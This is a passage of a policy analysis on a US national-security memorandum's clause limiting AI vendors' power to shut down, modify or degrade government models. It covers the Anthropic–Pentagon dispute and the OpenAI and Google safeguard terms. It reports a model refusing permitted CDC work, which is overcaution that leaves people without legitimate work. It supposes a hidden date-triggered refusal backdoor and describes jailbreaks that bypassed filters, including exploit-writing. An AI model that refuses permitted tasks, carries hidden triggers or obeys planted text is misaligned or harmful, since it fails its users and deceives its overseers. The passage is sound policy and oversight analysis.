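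A cloud company may want to stop a model for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an unpaid bill, a security breach or a decision to leave the government market. The assurance clause applies equally to the cloud company and the developer because both are commercial entities. GSA's suspension of Claude on USAi shows how easily a platform's operator can remove a model from many users at once. The clause does not restrict GSA, which is part of the government, but it would restrict a company that had the same power over a similar platform.

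An agency could require two people to approve any shutdown, one from the company and one from the government. That would stop a careless or hostile employee, but the company could still cut the electricity. The agency would be better protected if it held its own copy of the weights, had the right to run them on another host, and regularly practiced moving them. The first host could then interrupt the agency's use of the model only briefly.

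### Refusals and monitoring

A refusal learned in training is part of the weights, so the model will refuse the same kinds of request on any computer, including a government machine. This is why the commercial Claude model could refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 without any remote interference. That refusal is the government's best example of a safeguard getting in the way of official work.

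During the later contract talks, Anthropic wrote to the Pentagon that it had almost resolved the CDC's problem. The district court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the restrictions maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

At the July hearing, Harlow cited the incident as an example of the risk to the Pentagon. Lin objected that the CDC had been using the commercial model, with its restrictions. According to Parloff, Harlow answered that a built-in safeguard had blocked the CDC from a permitted use. Harlow said the Pentagon feared a similar failure when the lives of soldiers and civilians might be at risk.

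Lin's objection is a good answer to any suggestion of sabotage. Anthropic trains Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial version may refuse, so a refusal at the CDC is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave at the Pentagon. But Harlow's answer still has some merit. If he was right that the use was permitted, the safeguard blocked it by mistake. A model for military customers could make the same kind of mistake, and a unit in the middle of an operation might not have time to wait for a fix.

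The appeals court gave these refusals more weight. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the judges noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The judges may have meant several prompts at the CDC or incidents elsewhere. Either way, this shows that built-in restrictions can interfere with government work. Michael's warning was different: that Anthropic could shut down a running model.

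Whether the assurance clause forbids learned refusals depends on what it means to "prevent use of" a system. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests has decided in advance that some uses will fail. If that were enough to violate the clause, agencies could hardly buy any commercial model, since developers commonly train in some refusals. That would conflict with NSPM-11's order that agencies quickly adopt the most advanced commercial models. The clause more plausibly concerns a power the company still has after delivery. Anthropic cannot turn a refusal on or off in a model that the Pentagon has already deployed.

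A developer could build a kill switch that works without later access to the model by secretly training the model to refuse every request after a certain date. Testing with realistic prompts should find most ordinary refusals, but it could easily miss a hidden trigger that depended on a rare phrase. The agency would have to rely partly on the developer's honesty, or keep another developer's model ready as a replacement.

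Monitoring lets a vendor stop a model only if the monitor can intervene or the vendor can act on its results. Claude Gov's monitor meets neither condition, because it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene as it happens. If the Pentagon allowed such a safeguard on Claude Gov, whoever controlled its settings could block a whole category of military work without changing the model's weights.

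Letting Anthropic see the scores would be less serious. The company might learn that an agency had broken its usage policy, but it still could not stop the model. But if its contract with the cloud partner let it suspend a customer for breaking the policy, it could use the scores to decide when to do so. The agency would therefore need to read the contract as well as examine the software.

The assurance clause gives agencies no reason to remove monitors altogether, and they need some monitoring to meet NSPM-11's controllability requirement. An agency can satisfy both provisions by keeping the monitor and having its own staff read the scores and control the settings.

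## The power to modify a model and its safeguards

Vendors change AI systems far more often than they shut them down, so the words "materially modify" will probably create more routine work for agencies than the rest of the assurance clause. The clause protects an "AI system", which includes more than the model. The answers Claude gives someone at the Pentagon can change after a modification to the model's weights, the written instructions that accompany every prompt, the filters around the model, or the software that connects it to documents and other programs.

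Different companies may control different parts of an AI system. In March 2026 the military was using Claude mainly through Maven Smart System, a product of the contractor Palantir, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. If Palantir changes how Maven uses Claude, it modifies the AI system but not the model.

### What a company can change

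Replacing a model's weights is the most far-reaching change. The new version may differ from the old one in unplanned ways, and even brief extra training to fix one fault can affect how the model answers unrelated questions. An agency would be wise to treat every change of weights as material.

An agency can easily detect such a change if it runs the model on its own computers. Its staff can calculate a fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes if even one number in the file does, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file in use. If the vendor runs the model, the agency never holds the file, so it has to trust the vendor or send the same test questions every week and look for differences in the answers. These are hard to interpret because most models vary their answers a little anyway. A vendor might also keep the same model but store its weights less precisely, which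 makes the model cheaper to run and sometimes slightly less accurate. Few users would notice, but this could count as degrading the system.

Standing instructions are much easier to change. A host can put them in front of every prompt to tell the model what role to play, which sources to use or what to avoid, and can edit them in minutes without retraining the model. Suppose a contractor tells a model that summarizes intelligence reports to leave out any claim with only one source. The summaries would be shorter and might seem better, but an analyst would no longer see an early warning from a single informant. The change is clearly material for that analyst, who is unlikely to notice it because the summaries don't show that anything was left out. The same change would make no difference to a unit that uses the model to write code.

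Filters are separate programs, often small models called classifiers, that score each prompt or answer for signs of danger. The operator chooses the score at which the filter blocks a request. Users will quickly complain if a stricter setting blocks their work, but hardly anyone will notice a more permissive one, because it only lets more requests through. An agency therefore can't rely on complaints to learn that someone has weakened a safeguard. It needs a log of the settings, and its staff should regularly test the filter with requests it ought to block. A change to a monitor that only keeps records is probably not material, unless it lets the vendor see classified prompts.

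The software around a model determines which files it can search, how much text it receives and what actions it can take. Many changes to this software, such as moving a button, are trivial. But giving a model permission to send messages or run commands is material by almost any standard, because the model can then act on a wrong answer. The contractor that maintains the software would know about the new permission, but the model's developer might not, and it may never have tested the model for that kind of work.

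Since NSPM-11 does not define "materially", contracts will have to. The most accurate method is to measure the effect on the agency's own work. The agency and the vendor could agree on a set of test tasks and treat a change as material if the results shift by more than a fixed margin. However, they would have to test every change, including trivial ones, to find out which were material.

Sorting changes in advance would take less work. A contract could require approval for any change to the weights, standing instructions, blocking rules or permissions, and only notice for other repairs. This would delay some harmless edits, but the vendor would know which changes it could make without asking.

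### How a new version of Claude enters service

The Pentagon already had an approval process for new versions of Claude Gov before Trump signed NSPM-11. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, each new version that Anthropic delivers has to pass tests by the cloud companies and the Pentagon before it is used operationally. The Pentagon can therefore reject a version that performs worse than the old one.

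These tests are separate from the certification of the service as a whole. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude under FedRAMP, the federal program for vetting cloud services, at the highest security levels for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. That authorization concerns how well the service protects data, so an agency can learn little from it about whether the next version will summarize a report differently.

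In the California case, government lawyers wrote that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. Michael had earlier cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

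The Pentagon's tests would probably reveal an outright refusal. Slightly worse advice about one kind of operation would be much harder to detect, and testers could mistake it for an ordinary weakness. Judge Lin noted that, in its official record, the Pentagon neither discussed its ability to test each version nor explained why tests would fail to reveal hidden biases.

Lin also pointed out that many of the military's software suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The weakness is therefore real, but it applies to every developer, so it is a better argument for a general rule such as the assurance clause than for excluding one company.

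For Claude Gov, the clause mainly adds the requirement of "knowledge", because Anthropic already couldn't put a new version into use by itself. The developer knows what it set out to change, while tests only show how a model responds to the questions that testers think of. An agency could require each delivery to include a list of new refusals, changes to the training data and known faults, so that its testers could concentrate on those. A dishonest developer could leave something out, but the agency would then only have to prove that the list was false, which is easier than proving sabotage.

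Cloud companies and contractors may also be able to change filters or instructions after a model has passed its tests. The White House ordered the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI by early October 2026, including methods for "conformity verification". NSPM-11 does not define that term, which presumably means checking that a system still matches the version officials approved. Some of the methods may be classified, in which case vendors without clearances could not read the standards their products have to meet.

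The right to reject a new version is less useful when the agency has no good alternative. The agency can keep the old version without improvements or repairs, but it cannot train its own version of Claude. The appeals court made a similar point when it treated retraining as a form of control and wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

### Services that change continuously

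A vendor that runs its own service can change it without delivering anything to the customer. Developers of commercial chatbots often adjust the chatbots' instructions and filters when they find a problem, and may test a change on a small share of users first. The product keeps its name, and users may get no warning. If an agency depends on such a service, the assurance clause requires an approval step that the vendor has probably never had.

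An agency can ask the vendor to "pin" a version, which means keeping the same weights available for a fixed period. But the vendor could still change the instructions and filters. To control those too, the agency would need a separate government copy of the service. The vendor would try each change on a test copy and put it into service only after an official approved it. This would cost more, and the government's copy would often be behind the commercial one in features and fixes.

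OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon seems to leave such changes to the company. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service for classified work, with a "safety stack" that OpenAI runs. The company has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It plans to check that the Pentagon respects them partly by "running and updating classifiers". OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack and will not supply models with their guardrails off. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part.

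OpenAI argued that these measures protect its red lines better than a usage policy alone. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked to The Information, Amodei reportedly called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

This arrangement, as OpenAI describes it, appears to conflict with the assurance clause, because OpenAI could tighten its classifiers enough to block military work without asking the government first. The Pentagon accepted the deal in February, more than three months before Trump signed NSPM-11.

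The contract may give OpenAI less freedom than the company's description of it suggests. OpenAI published the contract language on permitted uses, which allows "all lawful purposes", but no language on who approves changes to the safety stack. The contract could require the Pentagon's consent for large changes, or classify routine classifier updates as immaterial. OpenAI last updated its public account on March 2, so the account does not cover any terms the Pentagon may have renegotiated after June.

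The two sides could reconcile the agreement with the clause if OpenAI designed the classifiers and a government official decided when each new one took effect. OpenAI would lose some of its discretion, and a stricter classifier might take effect too late to prevent a misuse the company had already discovered.

### When approval is worth the delay

Developers want to update safeguards quickly because attackers keep finding ways around them, but a hasty update can break something an agency needs. A simple calculation can help the agency decide how long a review should take. The example below uses illustrative numbers.

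Suppose a military supply office uses a model, which its vendor hosts, to process orders for spare parts. The developer discovers that a sentence hidden in an order can get past a filter and make the model approve a false order. It has a stricter filter ready, but the new filter might also block genuine orders. The office has to compare two expected costs:

- Waiting: harmful events per day × days of delay × harm per event
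- Updating without a test: chance that the update breaks the system × cost if it does

If attackers succeed once every 50 days and each false order costs $500,000, each day of waiting costs $10,000 on average, and a 30-day review costs $300,000. If the new filter has a 5 percent chance of blocking so many genuine orders that units run out of parts, which would cost $4 million, the expected cost of installing it untested is $200,000. The office would then do better to install it immediately than to wait, even if the review were certain to catch every fault.

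Real reviews miss some faults. Suppose a full review would catch 90 percent of serious faults and a three-day emergency review would catch 60 percent. The full review cuts the expected cost of a failure from $200,000 to $20,000, a saving of $180,000. Since each day of waiting costs $10,000, the full review is worth doing if it takes less than 18 days. The emergency review saves $120,000 and costs only $30,000 in delay, so it is better than a 30-day review or no review.

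The table gives the total expected cost of each option. The best option changes if failures cost more or attacks become more frequent.

| Situation | No review | Three-day emergency review | 30-day full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | $200,000 | $110,000 | $320,000 |
| A failure costs $40 million | $2,000,000 | $830,000 | $500,000 |
| Attackers succeed every five days | $200,000 | $380,000 | $3,020,000 |

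If the office also supplied ammunition during a war, a failure might cost $40 million. The full review would then be the best option, even though it would leave the office exposed to false orders for a month. If someone published the trick online, attacks might become ten times as frequent. Each day of waiting would then cost $100,000, and even the emergency review would be worth doing only if it took little more than a day.

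More generally, a review is worth its delay when the number of days it takes is smaller than this figure:

(share of faults the review catches × chance of a fault × cost of a fault) ÷ (harmful events per day × harm per event)

The assurance clause does not necessarily rule out a same-day update. It requires approval, but an official could approve a filter within an hour on the developer's advice and order a full review afterward. NSPM-11 requires agencies to test their systems, but it does not require every test to come before the change.

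A contract could prepare for emergencies by naming officials who can approve a change at any hour. It could also limit emergency changes to filters that staff can quickly switch back, so that units might lose an hour of orders instead of a week's if a new filter fails. An agency could also approve a narrow category of changes in advance, such as filters that block a newly discovered attack, and require the vendor to report each one before installing it.

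The office can also reduce the risk of waiting without the vendor's help. It could stop the model from approving orders automatically and have staff check them by hand until the review ends. The work would be slower, but the hidden sentence alone could no longer get a false order approved.

Nobody is likely to have all the information needed for this calculation. The developer knows how easily the trick works and may have seen it used against other customers, while the agency knows how much harm a failure would do and, on a classified network, may be the only one able to see the attacks. They would have to share what they know before either could judge whether a change was urgent.

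Actual delays could be much longer than 30 days. Kahn told Scientific American that software changes in the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. In the original example, a 90-day wait would cost $900,000, more than four times the expected cost of installing the filter untested.

Changing a model also creates a problem for users that testing the model alone would not reveal. People who have used Claude for months have learned which of its answers need a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's usual mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The problem is smaller with a new filter than with a new model, but it is a reason for agencies to tell users about approved changes and give them time to adjust.

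### When an agency wants looser safeguards

The government sometimes wants safeguards loosened. Reuters, as cited by CGTN (2026), reported that the Pentagon had been pressing AI companies to put their tools on classified networks without the standard restrictions on users.

Google agreed to help with such changes. In late April 2026 it amended its contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported. The agreement, as quoted by 9to5Google, requires Google to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's "full discretion" and noted that Google's contract was reportedly more permissive.

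The contract also states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. The article also reported that more than 600 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the deal "shameful" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), citing terms that included the promise to modify filters. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that the agreement's guardrails were "public relations language, not operational controls".

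Krell's criticism is fair about the stated limits on use, since Google cannot veto a lawful operation. The effect of the promise on filters is less certain, because the quoted wording does not specify how far Google must go or whether it may refuse a request it considers dangerous. It also mentions only "settings and filters". To remove a refusal learned in training, Google would usually have to train the model further, which the wording does not clearly require.

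The assurance clause does not prevent changes that the government requests, because the government knows about and approves them. The clause matters more when Google wants to tighten a filter on its own initiative. The reported terms do not address that case, and the reports predate NSPM-11, so they cannot show whether the Pentagon later added an approval requirement. xAI has also given the Pentagon broad access to its models on classified networks, but who controls their safety settings is apparently not public.

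The check on changes to safeguards is therefore uneven. A developer that wants a stricter filter needs a government official to agree, at least if the change is material, while an agency that wants a looser one may be able to approve its own request unless the contract gives the developer a say. Another commentator told ClearanceJobs that safety would become "a variable dial rather than a fixed standard".

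Agencies can have good reasons to loosen a filter. A team that studies chemical weapons has to ask questions that a commercial chatbot should refuse, and a refusal could hold up its work for days. But the same filter might stop an intruder who had stolen a team member's password. If several agencies share the system, loosening the filter for that team could loosen it for everyone. The agency would need the developer's advice on these risks because the developer knows what it built the filter to stop.

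A developer can still refuse such a request if its contract allows. The assurance clause limits the changes companies can make without approval, but it does not require them to make changes an agency wants. OpenAI wrote in February that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work".

If the developer has agreed to make changes on request, an agency could protect itself by having one office request them and another approve them. It could also restrict the looser setting to the staff who need it and set a date for the stricter filter to return. NSPM-11 doesn't specifically require these precautions, but it does require agencies to keep their systems reliable and controllable, whoever requested the change.

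## Withdrawing a model or refusing to supply one

A company can "pull" a model from the government by shutting off a copy that an agency already runs, ending a service that the company hosts, letting a contract run out, or declining to supply the next version. Any of these can leave a military unit without the model it wants. But the assurance clause protects systems that people already depend on, so it applies much more clearly to shutting off a running copy than to declining to supply a new version.

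| What the company does | What the agency loses | Whether the clause applies |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts off a deployed copy | A working model | Plainly |
| Ends a hosted service during the contract | A working model | Plainly, if staff depend on it |
| Lets the contract lapse | A hosted model, or the right to keep using a copy | Arguably |
| Declines to supply the next version | Later improvements | Generally not |

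### Where the clause applies

A company that shuts off a deployed copy literally prevents the use of a system, whatever its motive. Even a developer that switched off a military model in good faith, after finding a dangerous flaw, would have had a power that agencies are supposed to remove.

Ending a hosted service has the same effect on the people who use it. Developers of hosted models regularly retire old versions, usually with some notice, because they need the chips for newer ones. A vendor that offers no replacement has prevented use of the system, and one that moves the agency to a newer model has almost certainly made a material modification. Either way, the vendor would need the government's approval to retire the version for an agency that depends on it, even if it is retiring that version for all its commercial customers on the same day.

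A lapsed contract is harder to classify. If a vendor decides not to renew an intelligence agency's one-year contract for a hosted model, the service stops the day after the contract ends. The vendor arguably had the capability to prevent use of the system by refusing to sign again, and the clause contains no exception for expired contracts.

On the other hand, the government approved the end date when it signed the contract. If the clause covered a lapse, agencies could buy only from companies willing to promise service indefinitely, which would exclude most of the "diverse suppliers" that NSPM-11 tells them to use. The better reading is that the clause does not cover a lapse, but an agency that let a contract expire with no replacement ready would still serve the memorandum's purpose badly. It can protect itself with an option, often included in federal service contracts, to extend the service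 for up to six months while it moves to another model.

The clause generally leaves a company free to withhold its next version, since agencies do not yet depend on it. The White House also tells agencies in the memorandum to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", but this does not require companies to sell them. "Degrades" more naturally refers to making the existing system worse, though an agency might argue that its old model "degrades" as rivals get better ones.

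Security repairs are an exception worth writing into a contract. If attackers learn to trick a deployed model and the developer withholds the fix, the existing system gets worse in practice. A contract could require the developer to keep supplying repairs for a fixed period while leaving it free to withhold new models.

### The six-month phase-out

Anthropic did not try to withdraw Claude during its dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

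The government itself ended the relationship with Anthropic, and Hegseth demanded six more months of service, until late August. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Judge Lin blocked the orders against Anthropic on March 26, but her injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

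Trump and Hegseth asked Anthropic to keep supplying the military even though they had just dismissed it. The assurance clause later sought something similar from every supplier, which was service for as long as the military needs it. Neither man cited a law that required Anthropic to continue. Its existing contracts may have required it, but a social media post could not extend them. Anthropic had already agreed to help, so no court had to decide whether the government could force it to.

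The episode also gives some idea of how much notice the military needs. The Pentagon was still finishing the move of its classified work in September, more than six months after Hegseth's announcement. The injunction may have made the move less urgent, but if a vendor had left on 30 days' notice, some units would probably still have gone without a model for months.

Civilian agencies had far less time. On March 2, three days after Trump ordered them to stop using Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency that lists its dependencies and alternatives before signing a contract can work out how long a transition period to ask for.

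### What the Defense Production Act could compel

If Anthropic had refused to keep supplying Claude, the government's strongest legal tool would probably have been the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Hegseth had threatened to use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, identified two powers in the part of the act that Hegseth probably had in mind.

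One power lets the government require a company to fill its orders first. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, for example, it would have to process the Pentagon's requests before other customers'. Agencies regularly use this power, including for software, and its legality is well established.

The other lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. It is much broader but largely untested. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

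Whether this broader power could have given Hegseth what he wanted depends on whether Claude without usage restrictions counts as an existing product. The government could argue that it is the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power slightly favored the government.

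An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York rejected one such request. The FBI relied on a weaker law, so the government would start from a better position here. But forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a developer's training choices are protected speech.

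The act would be most useful against a vendor that wanted to end a hosted service or let a contract lapse, because the government would only be asking for more of a product that already exists. It could also plausibly reach a new version that the developer already sells to the public. The government would have a weaker case if it wanted a special version the developer had never built, or demanded the weights from a company that sells only hosted access.

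A company that defied an order would risk criminal penalties. It would more likely comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. The threat of an order may be enough, because a company may prefer a bad contract to an uncertain lawsuit. Anthropic did not give in to the threat, and by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped it, according to Lawfare.

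Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The administration was still using the act in late October, when it planned to spend money under it to increase fuel production, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. The power to spend money is separate from the power to compel a contract, so an agency that wanted to threaten a vendor today would first have to check that the compulsory powers are still in force.

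### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, part of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Claude Mythos 5 because of an order from another part of the government. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on June 9 together with Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

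At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

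The order came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An administration official told Axios that officials had earlier failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). They were alarmed by a report that someone had "jailbroken" the model, or tricked it into bypassing its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same.

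Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under previous arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defense editor that the agency's red teams, which test networks by trying to break into them, had also lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

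Service returned in stages:

- **June 26:** The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of US organizations, about 100 according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).
- **June 30:** The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 for users worldwide and announced that both models were back.

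Fable 5's users therefore had no access to it for almost 19 days. Neither Anthropic nor Nextgov said whether the NSA was among the organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26.

The suspension is an awkward test of the assurance clause. Anthropic clearly could stop a model that a military intelligence agency was using, but the NSA had used Mythos 5 for only a few days, so missions probably did not depend on it yet. It is more plausible that the agency depended on the Mythos line as a whole, since it was using an earlier version by April, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

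It is also unclear whether the government approved the shutdown. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, and Anthropic excluded everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. The government knew that foreigners would lose access, but that does not mean it agreed to NSA analysts losing the model. Trump did not address NSPM-11 to Lutnick, and the memorandum contains no procedure for one department to consult another before interrupting the other's supply.

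A contract cannot forbid the vendor to obey an export control order, but it could reduce the damage by keeping government users on a separate service where the agency has already verified everyone's nationality. With that arrangement, Anthropic could have cut off foreign users without cutting off the NSA. A copy on the agency's own computers would be safer still. However, Axios reported that Lutnick's order also required a license for domestic transfers, which might have delayed delivery of a new copy.

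### Promises to withdraw an unsafe model

A developer may want to withdraw a model because it has concluded that the model is dangerous. Developers publish safety frameworks that describe when they will add safeguards or hold a model back, and the public may reasonably assume that these promises apply wherever the model runs.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contains several promises of this kind. When Anthropic confirms a jailbreak of the most severe type, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations". It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards so that officials can test them. The post includes no promise to withdraw a model that Anthropic cannot fix, but suspension would be the obvious last resort.

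Anthropic can keep these promises on its own servers. It stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it can install a new filter itself. It has no such access on a classified network. There, it might learn of an attack only if the agency reported it, and the agency would decide whether to install the fix.

How much this matters depends on why the model is unsafe. If the danger is that criminals could misuse it, a copy used only by vetted staff on a closed network may be fairly safe. Anthropic accepts a similar argument when it gives trusted partners Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. But if the model behaves badly, for example by ignoring instructions or inventing evidence, every copy has the same fault. The military copy could then be the most dangerous, because people may act on its answers in combat.

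After delivering a model, the developer can warn the agency, stop supplying further copies and offer a replacement, but it cannot recall the delivered copy. Officials should take a credible warning seriously, but they may decide that losing the model mid-operation is the greater risk. The developer can then only advise them about that copy, whatever it has promised the public.

With a hosted service, the developer could still suspend the model as promised, but might break its contract by doing so. Suppose it has promised in a public safety framework to suspend any model with a certain fault, and has promised an agency not to suspend service without approval. If the developer finds the fault and the agency refuses to approve a suspension, the developer has to break one of the promises. The agency can probably enforce its contract more easily than the public can enforce the framework, so the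 developer has a strong incentive to keep the model running.

A developer can avoid this conflict by stating in its framework that government systems follow a separate process. It can also negotiate a contract that requires a named official to answer a safety warning within a day and lets the developer suspend the model if the official doesn't. Under the assurance clause, the agency would have to approve that arrangement in advance, and it might well refuse to treat silence as consent.

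The two sides could also agree on a less drastic measure than suspension. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. An agency could approve a similar fallback before an emergency, so that its staff would lose the new model only for some tasks.

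Outsiders may never learn which choice an agency made. If it kept a faulty model running on a classified network, secrecy rules could stop the developer from disclosing that its public promise had not been kept there.

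## How the requirement is enforced: contract terms, termination and waivers

An agency can enforce the assurance clause by writing the requirement into a company's contract or by ending the contract. Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 makes termination compulsory for some companies. It applies to conduct that conflicts with any of the policies in section 2, not just the use of kill switches, so a vendor could lose its contract over ideological bias in a model as well as over a secret change to one.

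### The order to end contracts

Section 3(b) divides responsibility for ordering terminations among several officials. Hegseth is responsible for systems run by or for the Pentagon that hold information vital to its mission. The Director of National Intelligence has the same duty for the intelligence agencies, and other agency heads for their own national security systems. The White House took this division from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, a law on protecting government computers.

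These officials "shall direct" termination, so they must order it once a company meets the test, unless they grant a waiver. Contracting officers, who normally have sole authority to sign and end federal contracts, would then carry out the order.

A company meets the test if it has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. One incident is not enough, but the memorandum does not specify how many are required, over what period, or whether a company's conduct toward another agency counts. It also does not provide for a hearing for the company before an official decides.

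This test concerns a company's past conduct, so it fits the assurance clause badly, because that clause concerns what the company is able to do. A cloud company that could shut down a military model, but never has, does not seem to have engaged in any relevant conduct. If it repeatedly refused an agency's requests to give up that power, the refusals might amount to a pattern, but an agency that never asked would have trouble finding one.

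Section 2 does not require companies to allow every lawful use. To enforce it against a usage restriction, an official would have to show that the restriction conflicts with something else in the section, most likely the instruction to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". That argument would be strained if the company was willing to supply its model promptly on its own terms. Breaking Defense interpreted the order as aimed at Anthropic and described it as covering any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. This is a plausible account of the motive, but it goes further than the text.

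Section 3(b) also covers contracts in which the company is a subcontractor. An agency has no contract with a subcontractor, so it has to act through the main contractor. Suppose a contractor sells the Army a planning tool built on another company's model, and that company meets the test. Read literally, the memorandum requires the Army to end the contractor's contract, even though the contractor did nothing wrong. The Army could do less damage by ending only the part of the contract that depends on the model, or by having the contractor switch to a different one. Contractors can protect themselves by building products that work with several models and by reserving the right to drop a developer.

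### Default or convenience

The memorandum lets officials end a contract "for default or for convenience". Both are standard terms in federal contracting, and which one officials use can make a difference of millions of dollars to a company.

The government can end a contract for convenience even if the company has done everything it promised. It pays for the work done so far and for reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the company expected to make on the remaining work. Courts rarely overturn the decision unless the government acted in bad faith or clearly abused its discretion.

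An agency can terminate a contract for default only if the company fails to perform it. Contracts for commercial products call this termination "for cause". The agency often has to give the company a chance to fix the problem first. After termination, the agency owes nothing for work it has not accepted, and it can charge the company the extra cost of buying a replacement. Other agencies can see the termination in government records when they decide whether to give the company new work.

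In a hypothetical example, a vendor has a one-year, $12 million contract to host a model. The agency ends the contract after four months, and the vendor spends $500,000 closing down the service. A replacement for the remaining eight months costs $10 million, $2 million more than the agency would have paid the first vendor.

| | Convenience | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for four months of service | $4 million | $4 million |
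| Payment for closing costs | $500,000 | None |
| Charge for the costlier replacement | None | $2 million |
| What the vendor keeps from the government | $4.5 million | $2 million |

Losing later contracts because of the default could easily cost the vendor more than the $2.5 million difference.

Officials can order a termination for convenience or for default only as far as the law permits, so the wording of the contract matters. If a host tightens a filter without asking, and its contract doesn't require it to ask, the agency can terminate for convenience but would probably lose a dispute over a termination for default. When a court or appeals board finds a default termination unjustified, it usually treats it as a termination for convenience, and the vendor recovers the costs of closing out the contract.

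If the contract does require approval, making the same change without it is a breach, and the agency might be able to terminate for default after a single serious incident. Agencies therefore have good reason to include the assurance clause in their contracts, and vendors to negotiate hard over which changes count as material. Some of the Pentagon's AI agreements fall outside the standard purchasing rules, so the right to terminate them depends on each agreement's wording.

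Termination affects existing contracts and is separate from the supply chain risk designation, which an appeals court upheld in Anthropic's case (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

### Waivers of up to a year

Ending a contract can cause the harm the assurance clause is meant to prevent, because a unit may lose a model it depends on. Section 3(b) therefore lets agency heads set up a process for granting exceptions where a relationship with a company is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security". The section's examples include operational needs, testing arrangements and sharing threat intelligence.

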